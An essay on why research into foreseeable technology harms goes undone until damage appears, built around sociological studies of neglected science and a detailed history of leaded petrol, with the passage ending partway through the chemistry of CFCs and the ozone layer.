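# Why research on foreseeable technology harms stays neglected until damage appears

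## What it means for harm research to be neglected

Competent people have repeatedly warned of a particular harm that a new technology might cause, when research to test the warning was affordable, but nobody did the research until the harm had arrived. Sociologists call such research "undone science". *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) applies the term to research that is unfunded, unfinished or generally ignored by scientists, but that social movements or other civil society groups think is worth pursuing. David Hess, a scholar of science and social movements who co-authored that paper, emphasizes funding in *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, where he describes the systematic underfunding of research that could bring significant public benefit. He dates the idea to an article that he and three others published in 2002.

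Both definitions are narrower than they look. Scientists have never studied most things, and nobody complains about most of those gaps. A gap becomes undone science when someone outside the funding system asks for the missing research, even if that person is wrong about what it would find. *Undone Science and Smart Cities*, a study of American opposition to wireless smart meters, includes groups that campaign for less exposure to electromagnetic fields. Even if research on the meters found no harm, it would have been undone science until someone did it.

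Frickel and colleagues attribute the gaps in research to the people who set research agendas. Modern research is expensive, and political and industrial elites decide what public and private funders pay for, so knowledge tends to grow where it suits those elites. They stress that this is only a tendency, since funders differ, elites disagree, scientists keep some independence, and a few projects are cheap enough to need no grant. In his 2016 book on the subject, Hess calls the result a "structured absence". Raza quotes the phrase in the review *Science as Social Struggle* but complains that Hess leaves capitalism in the background. That complaint is fair in the case of harm research. An economy that marginalizes unprofitable things will neglect such research even if no official decides against it, because the people who would benefit from it can seldom pay for it.

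### How the 2010 studies worked

The 2010 paper combines four pieces of fieldwork. Jeff Howard studied a 1990s dispute over whether industry around the Great Lakes should give up most uses of chlorine. He interviewed 27 regulators, advisers, campaigners and chemists and read the reports, testimony and trade press. Gwen Ottinger, who has an engineering background, interviewed more than fifty people and volunteered ten hours a week with each of two environmental justice groups, in California and Louisiana, while they measured air pollution near refineries and chemical plants. Sahra Gibbon spent two periods between 1999 and 2006 inside a prominent British breast cancer research charity and conducted more than 45 interviews and five focus groups. Joanna Kempner interviewed 41 American academics about "forbidden knowledge", which is knowledge that researchers consider too sensitive, dangerous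 or taboo to produce.

Interviews and fieldwork of this kind can show that a mechanism exists and how it works, but not how common it is. Frickel and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend beyond the health and environmental sciences, which three of the four studies cover. Howard worked for Greenpeace in the 1980s, before it joined the chlorine dispute he describes.

### Kinds of ignorance

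The sociologist Matthias Gross proposed a vocabulary for ignorance in a 2007 article, *The unknown in process*, partly because other writers were using the same words in opposite senses. Three of his terms matter for harm research.

*Nonknowledge* is a gap in knowledge that people can state as a question and think worth closing. For example, someone with a sampling device can measure how much benzene is in the air of a street beside a refinery during an accidental release.

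Frickel and colleagues use *negative knowledge* to mean a gap that people know about but leave alone because they think the answer is dangerous or not worth the trouble. One sociologist told Kempner that even a billion dollars would not make research on genetics and IQ attractive. The term's meaning is not settled. The psychologist Michael Smithson, explaining Gross's scheme, takes it to mean knowledge of what nobody can find out. His example, in *Ignorance*, is what his father, who died when Smithson was eleven, would have thought of his career. Frickel and colleagues' definition is more useful here because it describes a decision not to investigate.

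*Nescience* is not knowing that a question exists. In the days after Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, nobody was neglecting research on whether they cause cancer, because the question had not occurred to anyone.

In most disputes over undone science, a campaign group treats a gap as nonknowledge, which is worth filling, while the scientists it wants to recruit treat the same gap as negative knowledge, which is not worth pursuing. Nescience, a gap that nobody has recognized, does not count as neglect. A specific early warning ends nescience, so the date of the warning matters a great deal in judging who neglected what.

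### Research that no budget could finish

Some research is missing because nobody could complete it. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an advisory body of the United States and Canada, argued that governments should presume chlorinated chemicals dangerous as a class, given the record of DDT and PCBs. Regulators in both countries instead restricted a chemical only after a detailed risk calculation indicated that the specific chemical was dangerous.

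Their rule assumes that somebody can assess the chemicals one by one. The critics replied that there were tens of thousands of chlorinated products, by-products and breakdown products, perhaps hundreds of thousands, and that manufacturing produced mixtures whose exact make-up nobody could predict. Neither the money nor the methods for a systematic search existed. Howard calls this undoable science, meaning research that a rule or policy assumes is possible but that cannot be done with the available money and methods.

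Asking for more research, the standard response to a gap in knowledge, does not solve the problem of undoable science. Each further study of a single chemical supports a system that examines one chemical at a time and will never catch up with the rest. A 2001 international treaty required countries to phase out twelve pollutants, all of them chlorinated compounds. Negotiators had picked each on its own well-documented record, while thousands of less studied related compounds stayed unregulated.

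Brad Lienhart of the Chlorine Chemistry Council, an industry trade body, maintained that predicting what a product will do in the environment requires looking at its particular physical and chemical characteristics. He had a point, since chlorinated compounds do differ. But this is a reason to test them all, and it doesn't make doing so possible. The size of the task depends heavily on the burden of proof, the rule on whether harm or safety has to be shown (leaded petrol is the long worked example). Under the critics' proposal, companies would have had to defend a limited number of chemicals as both essential and safe. Howard considers this feasible and within the companies' means.

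The same dispute also contains undone science of the ordinary sort. It was technically feasible for chemists to develop non-chlorine alternatives systematically, but the work had no funding and no sizeable body of researchers, and one supporter of the industry dismissed it as a wish to return to a "pre-industrial Eden". Money could have filled that gap, but it could not have fixed the testing system, at least not with the methods of the time.

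### Disagreement over what is missing

People who want more research on harms often disagree about which research should be done. Gibbon expected decades of patient activism to have produced challenges to the scientists' agenda at the breast cancer charity she studied. Instead, she found supporters who raised money for genetic research, regarded it as a gold standard, and mostly thought it improper for lay people to steer it. A marginal wing of the movement saw the environmental causes of breast cancer as undone science. Frickel and colleagues suggest that most advocates may have seen the subject as negative knowledge.

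Artificial intelligence researchers also disagree about what counts as safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should cover social harms such as bias, surveillance and economic damage as well as catastrophic ones such as large-scale terrorism or harm from autonomous systems. It argues partly on practical grounds that if a narrow concept of safety causes policymakers to ignore work that would reduce harm, that is a reason to change the concept. People who accept the broad definition will count more safety research than people who reject it, and each side can accuse the other of crowding out the neglected work.

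Calling research on a harm "neglected" involves a judgment about what matters. Readers can check the claim when it specifies the harm, a date and a study that someone could have carried out. Without those details, it is hard to distinguish from a wish for more funding.

### Reasons other than money

Funding only partly explains why harm research is neglected. Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) give the full account of the 41 interviews in *Forbidden Knowledge*. They approached 95 people, drawing names at random from microbiology, neuroscience, sociology, computer science and industrial psychology at leading American universities, and adding drug and alcohol researchers from a database of federal grants. The constraint researchers cited most often was the mere expectation of punishment. CBS News reported in 2005, when the first results came out, that half of the interviewees felt held back by formal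 limits and more than half by unspoken rules.

Researchers learn which work to avoid from stories about colleagues. A drug and alcohol researcher described someone who left the field after losing state funding for a trial that taught alcoholics to drink in moderation. Campaigners can also deter research, as when a microbiologist avoided work on primates for fear of animal rights activists. Companies can block even studies they don't fund. A psychology student had to give up a thesis on sexual harassment because firms would not let her ask their employees about it. Some of the pressure comes from within the discipline, since 39% of the interviewees said that they or their colleagues had declined to pursue or publish work because it went against the field's accepted dogmas.

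A later episode comes close to separating the effect of fear from the effect of losing money. In 2003 members of the US Congress attacked a handful of research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and a list of more than 250 grants then reached the agency by mistake. Most of them concerned sexual behaviour or drug use. The NIH reviewed and defended them all, and withdrew none. About three years later, Kempner surveyed the 162 researchers involved for *The Chilling Effect* (2008), and 82 replied. Half of those who replied had begun to remove words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from their applications, another 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them, and 7% had recast their work as something less sensitive. About one in ten said that the attack had strengthened their commitment. People who felt threatened may have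 been more likely to reply, so the percentages are uncertain, but some researchers did give up topics even though they had kept their grants.

Job security does not obviously reduce self-censorship. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, a survey of 470 academics, found that those with tenure censored themselves as much as those without it and were just as afraid of the consequences.

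It would be a mistake to apply these numbers to research on technology, because sex, drugs, race and animal experiments are more inflammatory than most questions about a fuel additive or a piece of software. The same mechanism applies, though. A researcher needs a reason to take up a topic as well as the means, and a reputation for oddness, a senior colleague's contempt or a refusal of access by the company that holds the data can each remove that reason. A grant programme that ignores this may find few good applicants.

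### The dilemma of control

Timing is another obstacle, and David Collingridge gave the classic account of it in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted from his book in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Control gets harder because firms, workers and customers organize around the technology and gain an interest in keeping it. The benefits also tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, while the harms arrive late and are spread thinly over everyone.

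*Social Control of Technological Risks* rejects a strict reading of the dilemma, under which nobody can know a technology's harms early on and almost any failure to study them is excusable. It argues that new technologies frequently do damage through familiar mechanisms. Burning fuel gives off pollutants, and the materials in a product eventually become waste. Chemists and physicians can trace these flows before the whole technology matures. The article argues that harms are harder to foresee when they work through newly identified mechanisms or depend on how people and institutions respond to an invention.

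Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his argument, much of which is about ways around it. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that work tolerably even when someone makes a mistake, favouring decisions that can be reversed, and watching for the point at which a technology becomes entrenched. As Genus and Stirling read him, experience with similar technologies can also help to avoid the largest errors before anyone knows the new one in detail.

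Undone science challenges the first half of the dilemma. Collingridge treated early ignorance as a condition that comes with a new technology, but some of it exists because nobody paid for an experiment that was already possible. How much of the ignorance was avoidable differs from one technology to another. More money would have changed little where it was unavoidable, and Collingridge's advice about flexible designs is the best available for those cases. The neglect needs another explanation if the ignorance was cheap to remove.

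### Three failures that look alike

People use the phrase "the warning went unheeded" to describe very different situations. Sometimes there was no research, as with the alternatives to chlorine. Sometimes researchers produced findings, but the relevant experts did not believe them or accept them as evidence. And sometimes everyone who mattered believed the findings but did little about them.

Ottinger's study of air monitoring describes how officials discounted residents' evidence of pollution. Residents near refineries in Louisiana collected air in "buckets", cheap samplers that a Californian engineering firm had designed in 1994, and had it analysed by the same laboratory method that regulators use. In 2001 they announced that a sample taken near the Orion refinery in New Sarpy contained benzene at 29 times the legal limit. Officials rejected such comparisons because the state's limits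 were averages over eight hours or a year, and a bucket fills in minutes. The officials were right that a few minutes of bad air cannot prove that an annual average is too high. But the residents wanted to know whether short peaks make people ill, and the official routine of taking a 24-hour sample every sixth day was poorly suited to answering that. After residents in nearby Norco found high concentrations, Shell began an extensive monitoring programme there, but it too measured long-term averages.

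Air pollution is again an example of belief without adequate action. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites estimates that coal-fired power stations in the United States caused 23,600 deaths in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, a fall due to tighter controls. Existing knowledge was enough to show that the remaining plants were killing people. The article describes the same lag with cars, where manufacturers put millions of dirty vehicles on the road before governments made them clean up, although this type of risk was already well understood.

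More research funding helps only when the research hasn't been done. If findings exist but people don't believe them, other remedies are needed, such as independent replication or a change in what regulators accept as evidence. Failure to act on accepted findings is a matter for law and politics. One technology can suffer from all three failures in turn, and one failure can lead to another. For example, a young scientist who sees a colleague's results ignored has one more reason to work on something else.

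### Questions for each case

Telling these failures apart takes the same facts each time, whether the technology is leaded petrol or advanced AI:

1. Who warned of the harm, and when? A vague unease does not count; the warning has to name a harm and give a reason for expecting it.
2. What study was possible at that date, with the instruments and data of the time? This separates undone science from undoable science.
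3. Who could have paid for the study, and would the answer have cost any of them money?
4. What did a researcher stand to gain or lose by taking up the subject, in publications, posts, access to data and the regard of colleagues?
5. How much did funders spend on the question before the damage, and how much after it?

The cases that follow were chosen because they are well documented. They are not a random sample of technologies, and anyone choosing them today already knows how most of them turned out.

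## Leaded petrol and forty years of industry-funded research

Car engines of the early 1920s wasted most of the energy in their fuel. Engineers could get more out of it by compressing the mixture of air and petrol harder before the spark, but the engine then began to "knock", meaning that the fuel burned far too fast, noisily enough to cause alarm, and could damage the motor. Thomas Midgley, a General Motors researcher who later invented CFCs, found that adding one part tetraethyl lead to about 1,300 parts petrol stopped the knocking. A filling station in Dayton, Ohio, began selling the mixture on 1 February 1923. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, backed by General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, marketed it, and DuPont, a chemical firm with close ties to General Motors, manufactured the additive.

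Everyone involved knew that lead was poisonous. It builds up in the body, and physicians had long seen it harm painters and typesetters. But nobody knew whether the small amounts in exhaust fumes would hurt people in streets and garages.

### The warnings of 1922

In October 1922, four months before leaded petrol first went on sale, a chemistry professor named William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead oxide dust to hang in the lower air of busy streets, and he noted that the additive had already poisoned several people during early production.

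In *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz trace what happened to the letter. An Assistant Surgeon General, A. M. Stimson, took it seriously and wanted experiments. The director of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use of the petrol would show whether it was a risk to people. He advised the Service to rely on industry for data. Officials turned down a feasible study partly because they expected public use to reveal any harm.

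The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then asked the chairman of DuPont whether anyone had considered the effects on public health. Midgley replied that the question had received very serious consideration, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

The companies had approached outside researchers earlier that year. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, later produced correspondence beginning in March 1922 in which the companies asked him to investigate. He said that he and others in his field had been willing, provided no one dictated their work, and that the company then dropped the matter. A representative of Ethyl replied that it had gone to the US Bureau of Mines and Columbia University instead.

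### A government study with a corporate veto

General Motors paid for the Bureau of Mines study, and the Bureau supplied the laboratory and the government's name. The first contract, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 General Motors had obtained the right to see all manuscripts for comment and criticism before publication. Two months later Ethyl asked to add the word "approval" to those terms, and the Bureau agreed. Rosner and Markowitz found letters in which a Bureau official explained that staff avoided the word "lead" even among themselves because the trade name "ethyl" would do less harm if a letter leaked.

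The Bureau's researchers put monkeys, dogs, rabbits, guinea pigs and pigeons in a chamber and exposed them to diluted exhaust from an engine running on leaded petrol. They did this 188 times over about eight months, for three or six hours at a time. The animals grew normally, and the chemists found no stored lead in those they analysed. David Edsall, a Harvard dean with long experience of lead poisoning, and Cecil Drinker, who edited the *Journal of Industrial Hygiene*, were among the critics who thought this far too little to reassure a whole country. Henderson added that the air in real garages contained several times as much exhaust as the air in the chamber.

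Despite the veto, the Bureau's R. R. Sayers publicly reported some unfavourable results. When his team used five times the normal dose of additive, several species stored lead, and after six months the dust on the chamber floor was 10.5% lead. Those figures became some of the critics' best evidence. But because of the veto, few outsiders could take the favourable results at face value.

### Deaths in the factories

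Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's experimental plant in Elizabeth, New Jersey, died. Another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe neurological symptoms. Reporters soon learned of at least six earlier deaths at the General Motors site in Dayton and the DuPont plant at Deepwater, New Jersey. Workers at Deepwater called their building "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects. A supervisor at the Standard Oil plant suggested that his men had gone insane from overwork.

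The Bureau of Mines released its reassuring preliminary findings the day after the fifth man died. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol anyway. In February 1925 Henderson wrote letters pressing for an official commission, and that spring Cumming called a national conference.

The deaths drew attention to leaded petrol, but the men had inhaled the concentrated additive or absorbed it through their skin. Ventilation, masks and closed machinery could reduce that danger, and even Edsall believed that manufacture could become reasonably safe. Drivers and traffic policemen were exposed to a small dose every day for decades, and the effects were unlikely to appear as a cluster of dramatic deaths.

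### The conference of May 1925

The conference met in Washington on 20 May 1925 and lasted one day. Company scientists, university physicians, health officers and trade unionists attended. Ethyl had suspended sales two weeks earlier, after selling about 300 million gallons. The conference date comes from the official transcript, the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), and an advance report in The World, a New York newspaper. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* gives the date as 24 May.

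The industry's arguments were better than they look now. Many people feared that petroleum would run out, and Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called lead an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of petrol go 50% further. A naval officer testified that lead gave the Navy its only satisfactory aviation fuel. After 27 months of sales, no speaker could point to a confirmed case of poisoning among the public. Detroit's health department had interviewed 170 filling-station workers, most of whom had spilled the additive or the petrol on themselves, and found nothing worse than temporary burning and blotches. In the Bureau's tests, high concentrations of benzol, a rival fuel ingredient, had killed many of the guinea pigs that breathed them. Ethyl had also withdrawn the concentrated fluid from filling stations without waiting for an order.

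The companies' claim that nothing else would work was weaker. The historian Bill Kovarik, writing in a panel of Needleman and Gee's chapter, describes how Midgley drove a car to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on petrol containing 30% alcohol and praised the fuel for not knocking. Midgley's objection then was the price, about two dollars a gallon for alcohol made from farm waste. In April 1925, he and his superior, Charles Kettering, told the press that no other material known to science would do the job.

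Speakers spent much of the day arguing over who bore the burden of proof. Joseph Aub of Harvard estimated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year, and he wanted proof that this was not poisonous before sales resumed. M. DeM. Touart, a hospital physician who had treated poisoned workers, agreed. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on industrial poisons, observed that a manager could control conditions in a factory, but nobody could control them across a whole country. Howard replied that his company could not abandon such a valuable product because of fears, and that only proof of harm should stop it.

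The first draft of the conference's resolution asked Cumming to appoint a committee of experts to report by 1 January 1926 if possible, and called for sales to stop until then. Howard agreed that resuming sales at once would be a mistake, but objected "most strenuously" to the conference saying so. The version that passed unanimously kept the committee and endorsed as "wise" Ethyl's decision to suspend sales temporarily. The pause was therefore voluntary, and Ethyl could end it without proving anything, while the committee had about seven months to find grounds for a ban. Cumming could not have imposed a ban himself, since no federal law gave him power over poisons in petrol. Henderson complained that the position would have been quite different if petrol were a food.

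Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour organization, asked that the new investigation use only public money. The resolution passed without her clause. When Cumming asked at the end whether anyone objected to adding it, a delegate answered, "Not if you can get the money."

### No evidence of harm, and evidence of no harm

Needleman and Gee argue that the companies treated "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm". The first supports the second only if a study would have detected the harm had it existed.

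Edsall told the conference that he had heard only one piece of evidence that leaded petrol might be safe in garages, and that he could not accept it. It came from Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati who also worked for the companies. Kehoe had examined 30 men in Dayton who had handled leaded petrol or driven and repaired cars that used it, most of them for at least two years, and had found no signs of lead poisoning. If a fraction *p* of all such workers were ill and his examinations never missed a case, the chance of finding none among 30 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 9.5%. Kehoe's result therefore made an epidemic among garage workers unlikely, but it was compatible with illness in nearly one worker in ten. Burnham put the number of drivers, garage labourers and filling-station workers in the country at about 767,000, so illness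 at that rate would have affected more than 70,000 people.

The assumption that he missed nobody is also generous. Edsall told the conference that most people harmed by lead never develop the classic colic or paralysis. They have anaemia, digestive trouble or vague ill health, which an ordinary doctor would put down to something else. He dismissed reports that "nobody has been sick" as negligible evidence. Most of the reassuring testimony was of this kind. Emery Hayhurst of Ohio's health department, for instance, had written to the health commissioners of 13 cities, and the 11 who replied reported no illness. Few people knew that he was also a paid consultant to Ethyl.

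Evidence that leaded petrol did no harm would have required the long, careful study Edsall asked for, covering many people who lived and worked where the fuel was in general use. Kehoe did not claim to have done such a study. He told the conference that his data were inconclusive and that someone should continue the work.

### The committee's plea

The US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) contains the committee's report and the seven-month investigation behind it, which studied 252 chauffeurs, factory workers, and garage and filling-station attendants. The committee concluded there were no good grounds for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use.

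Its members had observed slight storage of lead in some of the people studied, and they warned that longer exposure might cause recognizable poisoning or chronic degenerative disease in susceptible people. They also warned that wider use might create conditions unlike any they had examined. They wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Public Health Service to ask Congress for money to follow people over many years. One member also recommended a continued search for alternatives, but the final report left this out.

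According to Needleman and Gee, the Service never did the research. Officials drafted *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation* for the states to adopt, and recommended a limit of three cubic centimetres of additive per gallon. Ethyl accepted the limit at once, which relieved the pressure for compulsory limits.

After the committee stopped, Kehoe and his colleagues continued investigating leaded petrol. *A Study of the Health Hazards Associated with the Distribution and Use* (Kehoe, Thamann and colleagues, 1928) began by citing the committee's call for further investigation and then reported their own. Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors gave $130,000 to found a laboratory in Cincinnati, which Kehoe directed. He later became an officer of General Motors and a consultant to DuPont. According to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all studies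 of tetraethyl lead for the next forty years.

This arrangement could mislead everyone without any fraud. The funders had no reason to pay scientists to look for subtle damage in people who felt well, and a scientist who suspected such damage needed money from somewhere else. Kehoe's measurements could be genuine while no one challenged what he compared them with, which mattered most.

### How the control groups hid the effect

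At the 1925 conference Kehoe presented chemical analyses of urine and stools from ten of his Dayton men and from ten others who had never worked with leaded petrol. To find the second group, his team went to Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had ever sold the product, recruited men through an employment agency, and asked each about any past work with lead. To Kehoe's surprise, all 20 men were excreting lead. The Dayton men's stool samples averaged about 0.5 milligrams of lead and the Columbus men's about 0.3, but the groups were small and their results overlapped widely, and he said he could not conclude whether the petrol was responsible.

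His guinea pigs had the same problem because he had housed treated and untreated animals in a room that also held returned cans of the additive. Lead dust got into all the pens, and the untreated animals ended up with almost as much lead as the treated ones. Kehoe himself told the conference that this had ruined the experiment.

Edsall thought the human results were so odd that there must have been a technical error. Aub had examined bones from 26 amputations and found lead in only seven, mostly from people with some past exposure. Needleman and Gee write that in another comparison, Kehoe's "unexposed" group consisted of workers from the same Dayton plant. When critics objected, he chose a farming village outside Mexico City, far from any industry. He tested the villagers' food, utensils and excreta, and found lead there too.

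A person's lead can come from nature (*N*), general pollution (*B*) and work with leaded petrol (*J*). An exposed worker carries *N + B + J* and a control carries *N + B*, so comparing them shows only the effect of *J*. Any illness that *B* causes occurs in both groups and cancels out. As leaded petrol spread, its exhaust became part of *B*, so the method was worst at detecting the harm that the public had most reason to worry about.

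Kehoe then concluded that, since everybody had some lead and most people seemed healthy, this amount was natural and the body could cope with it. The Mexican village seemed to support this strongly, but lead in utensils that people make is no more natural than lead in exhaust. To test the claim properly, somebody had to measure *N* by itself.

### A geochemist measures the natural level

When Clair Patterson of the California Institute of Technology began studying lead, he was trying to work out the age of the Earth and had no interest in petrol. He measured lead isotopes in minerals and put the age at 4.5 billion years. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he developed extremely clean methods of collecting and analysing them, and he began to wonder where the lead was coming from.

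By then no population on Earth could serve as an unexposed control group, so Patterson turned to the past. He analysed pre-Iron Age mummies buried in sandy soil and dated layers of Greenland ice. He also brought up tuna from deep in the Pacific. Needleman and Gee report that he and his colleagues eventually estimated that modern bodies held about 600 times the pre-industrial level of lead. In the symbols above, *N* was tiny and *B* made up nearly all the lead. Kehoe's workers, controls and Mexican farmers had all been heavily contaminated.

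Patterson set out the argument in a 1965 article in the *Archives of Environmental Health*. He proposed that scientists call modern lead levels "typical" and keep the word "natural" for levels that existed before human activity. Kehoe, who reviewed the manuscript for the journal, called Patterson woefully ignorant of biology but recommended publication because the argument "must be faced and demolished". The complaint had some merit, since Patterson had shown that people carried far more lead than their ancestors, which did not prove that the extra lead was making them ill. But he had removed the main reason for assuming it was harmless, which was the belief that modern levels were natural.

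Patterson's funders reacted quickly. Representatives of Ethyl visited and, in his words, tried to "buy me out through research support". He refused. The American Petroleum Institute then ended a substantial contract with him. The Public Health Service did not renew its long-standing one. Members of his university's board of trustees asked his department head to dismiss him. Part of this account rests on Patterson's recollections in 1992, and Needleman and Gee are firmly on his side. But the sequence resembles what they say happened to Henderson, who lost contracts with the Bureau of Mines and Standard Oil after he criticized the original study. Patterson kept his post and later won the highest award in geochemistry.

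In 1966 Patterson and Kehoe both testified before a Senate subcommittee. Kehoe said that he had been more responsible for developing information on the subject than anyone else in the country, and that the evidence of safety was better than ever. Patterson said that public health agencies had violated their duties by working with the lead industry to decide whether lead was dangerous.

### Teeth, intelligence and blood

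Significant federal money for research on lead and children's health arrived only after 1970, when the Surgeon General called for early identification of children with "undue" exposure. Herbert Needleman used some of this money to look for damage in children who had no symptoms. Past exposure was hard to measure because a blood test mainly reflects recent intake, but lead also settles in bones and teeth and stays there. Needleman and his colleagues therefore collected shed milk teeth from more than 2,000 children, measured the lead in them, and compared it with the children's intelligence and behaviour.

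A study published in 1979 found that children with more lead in their teeth had lower IQs, by about five points on average. Industry called this difference small. It may be small for one child, but it has a large effect at the extremes of a population. If IQ follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of children score below 70. If the mean falls by five points, the share below 70 rises to 4.8% and the share above 130 falls from 2.3% to 1%.

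A correlation like this cannot rule out every other explanation, since children with more lead may differ in other ways that affect IQ. Industry went beyond that objection and attacked Needleman's character, according to his own account in the chapter he wrote with Gee. Later researchers found IQ losses at much lower blood lead levels than anyone had considered dangerous in the 1960s.

Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead going into petrol in the United States fell by 50%, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. If nothing else had changed, and blood lead from petrol fell in proportion to the lead going into it, petrol would have accounted for about three quarters of the lead in people's blood. The true share was probably lower, because exposure from paint and other sources may have been falling too. Even so, such a large and rapid drop is hard to reconcile with Kehoe's view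 that people carried lead mostly because the Earth's crust contains it.

### Why lead left petrol

The deaths of 1924 led to some public research, but it lasted seven months. The phase-out also began before Needleman had published his study. General Motors sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and announced in 1970 that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters, devices that clean exhaust gases, to comply with the Clean Air Act. Lead ruins the platinum in these converters, so General Motors, which had helped to put lead into petrol, now needed it removed for reasons unrelated to its effects on children's brains.

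Medical officers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worried that lead would return if engineers found a substitute for platinum, so they pushed for a separate limit on health grounds, which the agency issued in December 1973. Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing among other things that lead in the air had not poisoned anyone. They won at first but lost on appeal in 1976. The appeals court held that under the Clean Air Act regulation should come before the harm and ideally prevent it, which was close to what Aub and Touart had asked for in 1925.

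Needleman's findings helped to complete the phase-out of leaded petrol. In *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*, Andersen and Clubb describe how economists converted lost IQ points into lost earnings, at roughly 2 to 3% of lifetime income per point, and how this helped persuade the Reagan administration to restrict lead in petrol further. In Europe, catalytic converters and lower taxes on unleaded petrol had reduced the use of leaded petrol so much by 2000 that the European Union's ban met little protest.

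Scientists in 1926 could not have discovered all of this. Aub and a chemist from Ethyl both told the conference that small amounts of lead in tissue were hard to measure, and a milk tooth contains very little, so Needleman's study was probably not possible then. Patterson's clean methods did not exist yet. But the committee had asked for something easier, which was for someone to keep examining garage workers and drivers as their exposure lengthened, using methods that its own investigators had just used on 252 people. This follow-up, which the government's own experts had requested in writing, is a clear example of undone science.

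## CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers put into refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. They react with almost nothing, which made them safe to have in a kitchen. But they damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chemists worked this out in 1974, eleven years before anyone published evidence of serious damage. CFC research had several funders, most of which had provided the money for some other purpose, whereas the makers of leaded petrol had paid for nearly all the research on that fuel for forty years.

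### A refused grant and a place on a ship

James Lovelock, an English chemist working from a home laboratory, invented the electron capture detector, which can find a few molecules of certain gases among a trillion molecules of air. In the late 1960s he wondered whether the summer haze over his Wiltshire village was smog from continental Europe. CFCs have no natural source and come mostly from cities, so he used them as a tracer, and he found three times as much in hazy air as in clear air. In the west of Ireland he found them even in wind off the open Atlantic. Either they had crossed the ocean from America, or they were building up everywhere because nothing removed them.

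In *Measuring the atmosphere*, an interview recorded in 2001, Lovelock recalled that reviewers rejected his application to the British research councils for a grant to measure CFCs from a ship bound for Antarctica. One senior chemist called the proposal "bogus" because CFCs would be hard enough to measure at parts per million, and "this clown" was claiming parts per trillion. Civil servants at the Natural Environment Research Council could not overrule the reviewers, but they let him travel on the research ship Shackleton with his home-made apparatus, which cost a few hundred pounds, and paid his fare home from Montevideo.

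The story of the refusal comes from Lovelock himself, thirty years later, and the reviewer's words may have become harsher in the retelling. The voyage is better documented. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for *James Lovelock’s notebook from the RRS Shackleton voyage* describes the original measurements from 1971 and 1972. *Gas Guzzling Gaia* (Aronowsky, 2021), a history that draws on Lovelock's papers, also describes him sailing as far as Montevideo, but gives the trip a different purpose. The oil company Shell was sponsoring him to find out how much atmospheric haze came from sulphur released by marine algae, and he collected seawater along the route. He therefore had a sponsor despite the refusal.

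Nobody yet suspected a harm, so this was not a case of a funder declining to investigate one. Lovelock wanted to track the movement of air, and had suggested in 1971 that CFCs could serve as markers for winds (Christie 2009, *Molina and Rowland*). The reviewers' mistake was to call a measurement impossible when he had already made it in Ireland.

Lovelock found CFCs in every air sample he tested on the voyage. His 1973 paper in *Nature* stated that their presence "constitutes no conceivable hazard". Reporter-Forum's *Ein kleiner Haufen Denker*, a German magazine piece, explains that Lovelock, who had a medical background, was thinking about doses. He had measured about 40 parts per trillion in the southern hemisphere and 50 to 70 in the northern, and people can breathe most poisons at such levels indefinitely without harm. He also feared that alarmists would seize on his figures. He was right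 that CFCs were not poisoning anyone, but his statement covered every conceivable hazard when he had considered only toxicity, and he regretted it fifteen years later.

### From the spray can to the stratosphere

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's work during a coffee break at a conference. According to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*, Lovelock had compared his estimate of the CFCs in the world's air with a DuPont chemist's estimate of how much had ever escaped. The two figures roughly matched, so almost none of the gas had disappeared, and Rowland wanted to know what would eventually happen to it.

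Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, explains what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere. Most gases are removed from the lower atmosphere in one of three ways. Some absorb visible sunlight and break apart, some dissolve in rain, and most compounds with carbon-hydrogen bonds react with other substances in the air. CFCs do none of these things, so they drift until a few of them reach 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the oxygen and ozone that shield the air below from the shortest ultraviolet wavelengths. There, that ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off them. Only a tiny fraction of the gas is that high at any time, so an average molecule of CFC-11, the CFC that Lovelock tracked, lasts about 50 years.

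A free chlorine atom (Cl) soon meets a molecule of ozone (O₃), and two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

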